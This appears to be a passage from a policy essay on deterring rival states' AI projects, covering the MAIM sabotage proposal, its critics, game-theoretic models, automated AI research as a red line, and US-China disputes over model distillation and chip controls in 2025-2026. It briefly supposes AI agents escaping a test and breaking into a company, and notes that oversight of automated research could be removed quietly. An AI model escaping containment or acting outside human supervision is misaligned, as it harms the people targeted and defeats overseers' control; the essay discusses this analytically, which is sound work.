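Punishment may also persuade other governments that breaking a norm is safer than keeping it. Iran stayed in the NPT without a bomb and suffered two bombing campaigns, while North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has faced only sanctions. Iran's state broadcaster reports that some Iranians now want their country to leave too, including members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader (Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026)). A state developing forbidden AI might similarly conclude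 that it should finish before anyone can stop it.

AI would be harder to contain than Iran's uranium in one respect, because a trained model can be copied. Iran stored much of its uranium in tunnels at Isfahan that are visible from space, whereas a developer can copy a model onto portable drives within hours and keep the copies in several countries. Destroying the developer's chips might therefore prevent the next model but leave the forbidden one intact. A coalition that wanted to rely on force would have to act before training finished, when the evidence of a breach would usually be weaker.

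## Threatening to disable a rival state's AI project

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to disable it before it succeeds. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such threats could keep the great powers from racing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that many people credit with preventing nuclear war.

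Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task, would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Those rivals can disable a project to build it.
3. Every major power knows both of these things.
4. So each holds back, because it expects its rivals to disable any such project before it succeeds.

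Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to the proposal's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even a state's allies would have reason to want its project stopped, because the state might lose control of a superintelligent system.

Under the proposal's escalation ladder, a worried state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The attacker starts low to learn whether milder measures work. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to discuss their red lines, accept some inspection, build data centres far from civilians, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that nobody could stop them.

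States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. It suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise without anyone adopting Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a policy.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether leading in AI would bring so much power. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States. It might also steal an American model, or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back at a more advanced opponent. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that a short lead could still become a large advantage if AI speeds up AI research. If the leader's research becomes twenty times faster, it would do work that once took ten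 years in the six months before its rival reaches the same point.

### Denial, punishment and the missing norm

MAIM relies on denial for most of its escalation ladder, where the threat is to disable the rival's AI project. At the top of the ladder it threatens attacks on other targets, which is punishment.

Denial alone may not deter a state that badly wants to win. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that halts its own project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged. A threatened state might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

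Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the state still expects to gain 20 − 5 = 15 by going ahead. The table shows how large an extra penalty, imposed whether or not the sabotage works, would make the state indifferent between going ahead and stopping.

| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Extra penalty needed |
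|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 50% | 45 |

The penalty must be larger if the state fears that stopping would help its rival win. If stopping would raise the chance of the rival's victory by 20 percentage points, and that victory would be a loss of 100 for the state, the penalty has to be 20 larger in every row.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. States could reserve their threats for the most dangerous methods, so that the rival chooses safer ones. Suppose the state in the example could take a slower route that is worth 40 and provokes no attack. If both routes cost the same, it prefers the slower one when sabotage has more than a 60% chance of stopping the faster one. Steering a rival is therefore much easier than making it give up, provided that the slower route is safer and the rival believes that nobody will attack it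 for taking that route.

It is harder to say which norm MAIM would enforce. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently treat training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right that norms will change, but for now a state that carried out the threat would be trying to create a norm against building superintelligence. A rival that had never accepted that norm would see the sabotage as an attack on a lawful project and might feel entitled to retaliate.

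Each major power is both a potential punisher and a potential target, so no dominant actor is needed. In the TIME opinion piece *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that even Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, might threaten to sabotage an American project.

A state that attacks a rival's AI project to protect its own survival has a reason to act even if nobody else is watching and no later breach is possible. It doesn't need the reputational motive that leads states to punish breaches when the punishment itself leaves them worse off. Free riding is still a problem, because if China and Russia both feared an American project, each would prefer the other to attack it and suffer the retaliation.

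### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the general literature and applies them to the proposal. Most of the arguments Hendrycks and Khoja made that September relate to at least one of these conditions, though they did not address the list item by item.

| Condition | MIRI's verdict | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
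| A state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful: automated research may be so close to superintelligence that a response comes too late | Most projections allow months or years, and inspection would make earlier lines possible |
| Others can monitor the line | Not met: even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do | Spies already watch rival projects, and deterrence gives states a reason to accept inspection |
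| States can communicate the line clearly | Not met: the proposal leaves it imprecise | A vague line can deter, and talks can make it clearer |
| The threatening state is able to act | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it | AI projects depend on large, exposed data centres and fragile supply chains |
| It is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks, although a ladder might help it show resolve | Once leaders see the danger, they will find sabotage easier to justify |
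| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | Probably not met without attacks on wider targets | Threats can slow a project and change its methods even if they don't end it |
| The target responds to costs | Uncertain: caution helps, while fear and ambition do the opposite | A state that expected a strong response would not race at any price |

MIRI regards the red line as the main problem, partly because the argument about inspections is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that threatening sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the state has to tie its threat to a particular breach, and without inspections it may not be able to tell whether that breach has happened. MIRI sees one way out, which is to threaten other AI projects or unrelated assets until the rival allows inspections. That would be blackmail, which states usually resist.

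The problem is less circular than MIRI suggests. A government can see a very large data centre by satellite and learn something from spies, which may be enough to justify demanding an inspection. It could also threaten to respond if the rival refuses, since a refusal is easy to observe. But a state might refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting other secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence that it had crossed the line.

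Both sides cite features of today's AI industry when they argue about whether a state could disable a rival's project. MIRI points out that developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model and that attackers would struggle to reach hardware spread across many sites. It adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that protecting itself would take a developer a lot of money and time and set it far back in the race. They expect security to stay poor while companies compete on speed. But if MAIM made governments fear sabotage, they would have a reason to pay for better security, which might gradually make sabotage harder.

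MIRI questions whether the target state's leaders would calmly weigh gains against losses. A government might accept a terrible gamble because it believes it will otherwise lose everything. It might also let private companies race because it fears that any interference would ruin its chance of winning. Neither the United States nor China seems content to stay second in AI, which makes both harder to deter than states satisfied with their position.

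### Who deters the saboteur?

A state may hesitate to attack a data centre if the attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

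Whether a state would attack depends heavily on what the attack would achieve. Suppose a state considers a war three times as bad as a rival's victory. If an attack would lower the rival's chance of victory by 30 percentage points, the state would accept up to a 10% chance of war. If the attack would only delay the project and lower that chance by 3 points, the state would accept no more than a 1% chance of war. States are therefore less likely to try sabotage if they doubt it would work.

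Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to make a different point, that a red line can be vague and still deter. They note that generals have spoken of a nuclear response to destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly which attacks would qualify, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if this threat is as effective as they think, it might also protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

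The power grid example also concerns using a weapon, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a rival from developing one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks that deterring development is much harder, because nobody can describe a future superintelligence well enough to say when a rival is about to have it. Great powers have had little success in deterring one another from developing cyber weapons, and more in deterring specific attacks, which supports her view.

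Secrecy could make sabotage safer for the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody knows who caused the damage, since a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to begin. That holds when sabotage deters by denying success, but they also say that early sabotage can signal that a rival has crossed a line. The rival will miss that signal if its engineers mistake the failure for an accident, and will misread it if they blame the wrong country. An attacker that wants its sabotage understood as a warning therefore has to give up secrecy.

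Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD and list seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of retaliation that would survive an attack, retaliation that would succeed and secure control over the weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is unfair because MAIM relies on acting first, not on retaliation. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less convincing since September 2025, because force has set Iran's programme back but has also left inspectors unable to find much of its uranium.

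*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became well protected against covert sabotage, the threat to disable them would rest on missiles alone and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid such protection for this reason. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, an idea they take from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Neither side then had much reason to strike first, because the other had weapons that could survive the attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war.

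The disagreement is about which danger matters more. Resilience helps if the main danger is a war that begins with an attack on a data centre, because the attack would achieve less. But if the main danger is a reckless project that escapes its owner's control, resilience makes it harder for others to stop the project when they need to.

### Mistakes about a rival's progress

A state willing to disable a rival's AI project also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold identifies four obstacles to this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. A breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence agency can report it. The work is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks the same as spying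 to steal its secrets.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior American officials said that it had surprised them. A government that had only counted Chinese chips would have underestimated what DeepSeek could do, because chip counts don't measure improvements in algorithms.

States could also overestimate how close a rival is to success. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistakenly concludes that China is close to superintelligence. High stakes make such errors more likely to end in an attack. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, while an attack that is sure to prevent it would do the state 20. The state is better off attacking whenever it thinks success is more than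 20% likely. If it acts on well-founded estimates of 25%, three out of four of its attacks will hit projects that were not about to succeed.

The rival can make the same calculation. Once it expects to be attacked on suspicion alone, it has a reason to strike first, which gives the other state a reason to strike even sooner. This can happen even if neither state is building superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that it would be just as dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would at least bring talks, inspections and a known order of responses. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it is weaker against Mazarr's proposal, since states can hold talks and allow inspections without also preparing to attack each other's data centres. Defenders of MAIM doubt that rivals would agree to any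 of this without a threat, and they may well be right about two governments that distrust each other.

### What models and war games predict

Formal models disagree about whether threats of sabotage lead to restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the games include accumulating risks to everyone, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

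This result is quite different from MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage makes sabotage unnecessary. Two countries that constantly attacked each other's laboratories would have little reason to respect the red line, since each would expect the damage either way.

The outcome was similar in two role-playing games about the AI race that MIRI describes, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both carried on more slowly. MIRI's writer had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though the sample was small. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another such game, in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Players in these games know that nobody will die, so the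 results may exaggerate how readily real leaders would attack.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because racing is so dangerous. For example, holding back might be worth 3 to a state if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. Racing might be worth 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

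Even a modest threat can help in this setting. If racing brings an expected loss of 0.5 from sabotage, the state needs to be only 25% confident that its rival won't race in order to hold back itself. The same threat would not deter a breach in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where the gain from a breach is 1. MAIM's prospects therefore depend partly on how leaders weigh the advantage of being first against the dangers of uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war, a trade-off that RAND has also modelled. Threats have to be very large if leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize, but may only have to reassure each side that the other won't race if leaders believe it could kill them too.

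### Fully automated research as a red line

MAIM's defenders most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design better AI systems without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Laboratories' reports from 2026 suggest that this distinction, though clear in theory, will be much less clear in practice.

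In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

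By their own accounts, neither company had crossed the line, but a foreign government trying to judge how close they were would get a different answer from each measure. Anthropic looked most of the way to the line by lines of code and about a quarter of the way by the share of research that Claude led. OpenAI's figures instead measure task length and how often someone had to step in.

Gradual change makes the problem worse. Anthropic's figure rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, or roughly four points a month. If it keeps rising at that rate, no single month will stand out as the moment to act. A rival that threatened war over an increase from 60% to 64% would look absurd, as it would over each later increase of the same size. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, compares this to salami slicing, a tactic in which a state takes what it wants in pieces too small to fight over. Ordinary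 competition between companies produces the same result without anyone intending it.

The effects of automation may also arrive late and all at once. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. The table shows how long a year's research would then take.

| Share of research done by AI | Time for a year's research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 9 months |
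| 80% | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 18 days |
| 99% | 4 days |

Experiments and scarce computing power also slow real research, so the true gains would be smaller. But the pattern explains why a rival needs the most precise information when a laboratory is close to full automation. An uncertainty of nine percentage points would hardly matter today, but an observer who knows only that a laboratory has automated between 90% and 99% of its research can't tell whether that research is ten times faster or a hundred times faster.

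The last step might not be visible. If AI already led nearly all the research under human supervision, managers could remove the supervision by changing a few permissions, and the buildings, chips and electricity use could stay the same. Hendrycks has said that a recursion would probably take months and that others could detect it. They may be able to detect its results, but a government that waited for those would lose part of the time it had to respond.

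Threats could also make the evidence scarcer or less reliable. Outsiders know these figures because the companies chose to publish them. If reporting 26% made a cyberattack more likely, a company would have good reason to stop publishing, or to count its work in a way that gave a lower number.

Hendrycks and Khoja would let states begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. They point out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them. But courts decide what such a word means in each case, and the losing side normally accepts the ruling. Rival states have no such court, so a disagreement about whether a laboratory's research was "fully" automated could end with each side sure that the other had broken the rules.

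MIRI would move the line back to things that are easier to count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, as in its treaty draft discussed in the previous section. An earlier line leaves more time to respond to a breach, but it prohibits much harmless work and delays the benefits of AI. States might instead agree on a narrower rule, such as requiring a named person to approve every large training run and letting inspectors check the records. A laboratory could satisfy this rule with someone who approves everything without reading it, so inspectors would have to ask how often that person says no.

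## The United States and China in 2025 and 2026

In the second half of 2026 the United States acted against Chinese AI developers and their suppliers over copied models, trade secrets and access to American chips. It accused none of them of breaking a safety norm that China had accepted, so these episodes can't show whether punishing such a breach deters others. They show what the two governments are willing to punish and how differently they explain it.

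The two countries had agreed on very little about AI when the year began. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump met Xi in October 2025 to settle the trade truce described earlier, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which they could cooperate. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) called the White House's response unclear. Two days later Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set rules and might be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

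### The dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a more capable one, which gives it some of the better model's abilities at a much lower cost. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fake accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account may not have looked unusual.

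On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download, and said it performed almost as well as Anthropic's Fable. American technology shares fell. Five days later Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's top technology official, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's powerful GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

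The public case that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 rested largely on the government's word, since Kratsios wrote only that "we have information". Anthropic's February figures couldn't support the charge, because the company didn't publish Fable 5's safety documentation until June. The American government then had Fable withdrawn over security concerns, about a month before K3 appeared. Unless Moonshot had access some other way, it had a few weeks at most to collect Fable's answers. That is probably enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build most of one as large as K3.

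The claim about chips was easier to check, since servers have owners and locations, but the law was less clear than Kratsios made it sound. American rules already restricted sales of such chips to any company with its headquarters in China. Renting them in someone else's data centre was less clearly restricted. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), export officials had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules. Somebody therefore probably broke American law if Moonshot bought the servers, but perhaps nobody did if it rented them.

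Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations "entirely unfounded" and said China respects intellectual property. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. That explanation doesn't rule out the accusations, because a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train it on a rival's answers.

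Both governments therefore endorsed a general rule against theft but disagreed about whether Moonshot had broken it. They had never agreed that distillation counts as theft. Anthropic's terms of service bind its customers, and Anthropic, rather than the US Treasury, would ordinarily respond to a breach.

One could also have argued on safety grounds that if Fable was dangerous enough for the American government to withdraw it, a freely downloadable model with similar abilities would undo the precaution. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, came close to this argument when she wrote that Chinese theft of American models creates serious national security risks. Kratsios, however, complained of "stealing proprietary U.S. technology and undermining American research". Other developers could learn from his post that they should not steal American models, but not which tests to run before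 a release.

### After the accusation

In the months that followed, American companies did more to slow Chinese developers than the threat of sanctions visibly did. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Anthropic and OpenAI worked to block such traffic. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that these safeguards had helped to delay its next flagship model, which the company had planned for November (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

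This is deterrence by denial. It supports the argument made in July by the technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences. But the evidence is weak, because the source was anonymous and people at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame someone else.

On 19 October Washington imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies that it accused of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI technology. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), it used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had applied only once before and never to a Chinese company. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and said Chinese progress came from sustained investment in research.

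A week later the ministry published draft rules of its own, under which it would both investigate and judge cases. If it found that a foreign company had infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that threatened national interests, it could stop the company from investing in or trading with China and bar its staff from entering. Officials rarely write such rules in a week, so they had probably started before the American sanctions, but American companies would almost certainly have noticed the timing. The draft would let the ministry lift a penalty once the offender stops or pays compensation, much as the law of countermeasures requires.

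### The San Francisco Declaration and the chip rule

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group now has 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and mentions criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine of the participants, including India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration.

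The declaration's ten signers promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "hostile actors" and to cooperate in enforcing one another's rules. Tseng notes in The Epoch Times that the text doesn't name China. Five working groups are supposed to implement the declaration, including one on AI security and resilience. It may become a shared norm among the signers, but China didn't sign it and so can't breach it.

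On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, released a rule with a much more immediate effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using computers in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Several linked data centres count as one. The limit also covers chips already installed if a data centre later starts using them for such a customer,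 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond by imposing import restrictions or blacklisting companies.

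The rule limits Chinese developers' computing power however carefully they test their models, so for them it is denial rather than punishment. It punishes data-centre operators and the governments that host them, which are also the most likely to change their conduct. Some had begun to adjust before the rule appeared. Malaysia's trade minister had announced the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

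In a rule dated 25 November, the Commerce Department added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List. It will normally refuse licences to supply them with anything covered by its export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department did not say that any of them had diverted chips.

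Listing companies on suspicion can weaken deterrence, just as wrongful penalties can, because a company that may be listed anyway has less to lose by evading the rule. The department's best argument for doing so is that it can't recover chips once someone has smuggled them to China, so it has to act before it has proof.

### Costs, and an unclear message

The rule quickly hurt its main targets. Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot had been releasing a major model about every six months, but Reuters' sources said it expected to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That would put its next flagship in mid-2027. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, but the limit applies worldwide, so it would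 have to use a licensed supplier or stay under the threshold.

Part of the burden of the punishment also fell on three American partners, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, in the same week they signed the declaration. BIS announced licence requirements for chips going to Singapore on the day Singapore signed. The United Arab Emirates now needs licences for all but certain approved buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers of advanced chips in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval.

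It was also hard to tell how firmly the American government supported its own rule. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split between departments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling chips to China, and Bessent had complained about delays at Lutnick's department. When asked about these divisions, Trump said "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

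Domestic politics confused matters further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. A court might also overturn the rule. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data-centre owner in Johor could reasonably wonder whether the rule would survive if the faction that wrote it lost influence.

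### What the leaders agreed

During these disputes, Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

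The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and ended without a major breakthrough. China's account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, but didn't mention AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the leaders left in place the trade truce, which they had extended in September to 10 January 2027.

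The two sides made similar statements about human control of AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should together "ensure that AI remains under human control". Both statements appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

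These statements are the year's nearest thing to a shared safety norm, but Bessent's is about armed forces, while Xi's covers AI in general. Bessent's version also sets two different limits, one on "any" decision and one on "major" actions. An AI system that picks targets for a small drone without human approval would break the first limit but might satisfy the second. Neither government could easily tell whether a human had made the other's decision.

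The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says that he did not explain what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a considerable change, because Trump had previously argued that regulating AI would help China win.

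### Do sanctions threats damage the talks?

When Bessent first threatened Moonshot in July, Shafaqna (2026) reported that analysts expected such threats to severely hamper AI safety talks. This is plausible, because a government that hears its companies called thieves may refuse to share information about their accidents, and officials who want cooperation lose influence to those who don't.

The talks went ahead anyway. The leaders agreed on the incident channel two months after the threat. They discussed human control a month after the October sanctions and four days after officials published the chip rule. So the strong version of the claim, that threats stop talks, looks wrong for 2026.

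Harm to the substance of the talks would be harder to see. Suppose a Chinese developer's agents escape from a test and break into an American company. To report this through the new channel, China might have to say where the model was running. If it was running on Nvidia chips in Thailand, the United States could use the report to put the data centre on the Entity List and cut off the developer's computing. The developer would be better off keeping quiet. The United States could remove this problem by promising not to use incident reports in export cases, but some evasion would then go unpunished.

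Others argue that pressure gets China to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop export controls from escalating and should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader. This suggests that Beijing valued the relationship more as the controls tightened, and the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets it that way.

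China was willing to talk before any of the 2026 measures. Xi had proposed cooperation on AI in October 2025, and the United States had been the reluctant party. If anyone changed position on AI safety during the year, it was Trump. NPR connects his announcement with a run of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace his cyber director. The outages may have done more to bring about the talks than American pressure on China did. The controls gave Beijing a reason to negotiate about the controls, which is a separate subject from AI safety.

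Pressure can also provoke retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the chip rule and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. An obvious option was to reinstate its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions with its own.

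### Norm enforcement or competition?

The table sets out which rule the United States relied on each time.

| American measure | Rule invoked | Had China accepted it? | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| July threat against Moonshot | No theft of American models; American chip controls | The general rule against theft, but not that distillation breaks it | Chinese developers |
| October sanctions over Google's secrets | No theft of trade secrets | Yes in general, though it denied the charge | Chinese developers |
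| San Francisco Declaration | Protection of the signers' technology | No | Suppliers and partner states |
| November chip rule | American chip controls | No | Data centres and their governments |
| Megaspeed listing | American chip controls | No | Intermediaries in Southeast Asia |

American officials describe the last three as matters of national security. The chip rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten the United States. In December 2025 an American official called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", as LatestLY reported. On this view, a country that restricts what its own companies sell need not show that a customer broke a promise.

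Chinese officials and state media see the same measures as a way to protect American dominance. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objecting to "exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signers of politicising the AI supply chain and building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

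The American government has supplied much of the evidence for the Chinese reading. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must win the AI race and make American-led systems "the global default". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the group's purpose as competing with China. Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. That condition depends on how far ahead the United States is, so a Chinese developer can't meet it by behaving better.

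The rule sorts customers by where they are headquartered, so a careful Chinese laboratory gets less computing power than a careless American one. It also formally repealed a control on exporting the trained weights of advanced models. Officials had never enforced that control, but guarding such weights is a common safety norm.

Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that Helberg had also defended selling some Nvidia chips to China. That position fits a policy of keeping customers better than one of punishing violations.

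The American security worry may still be sincere. A government can fear what China's armed forces would do with more computing power and also want its own companies to win, and the same rule serves both aims. China's motives are also mixed. Its proposed global body would give it influence over rules that the United States now dominates, and its draft on trade secrets protects China's "development interests" as well as its security. But bystanders to the American measures in 2026 had good reason to conclude that Washington punishes challenges to its lead, and little reason to expect a penalty for an unsafe release.

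### What would have to change

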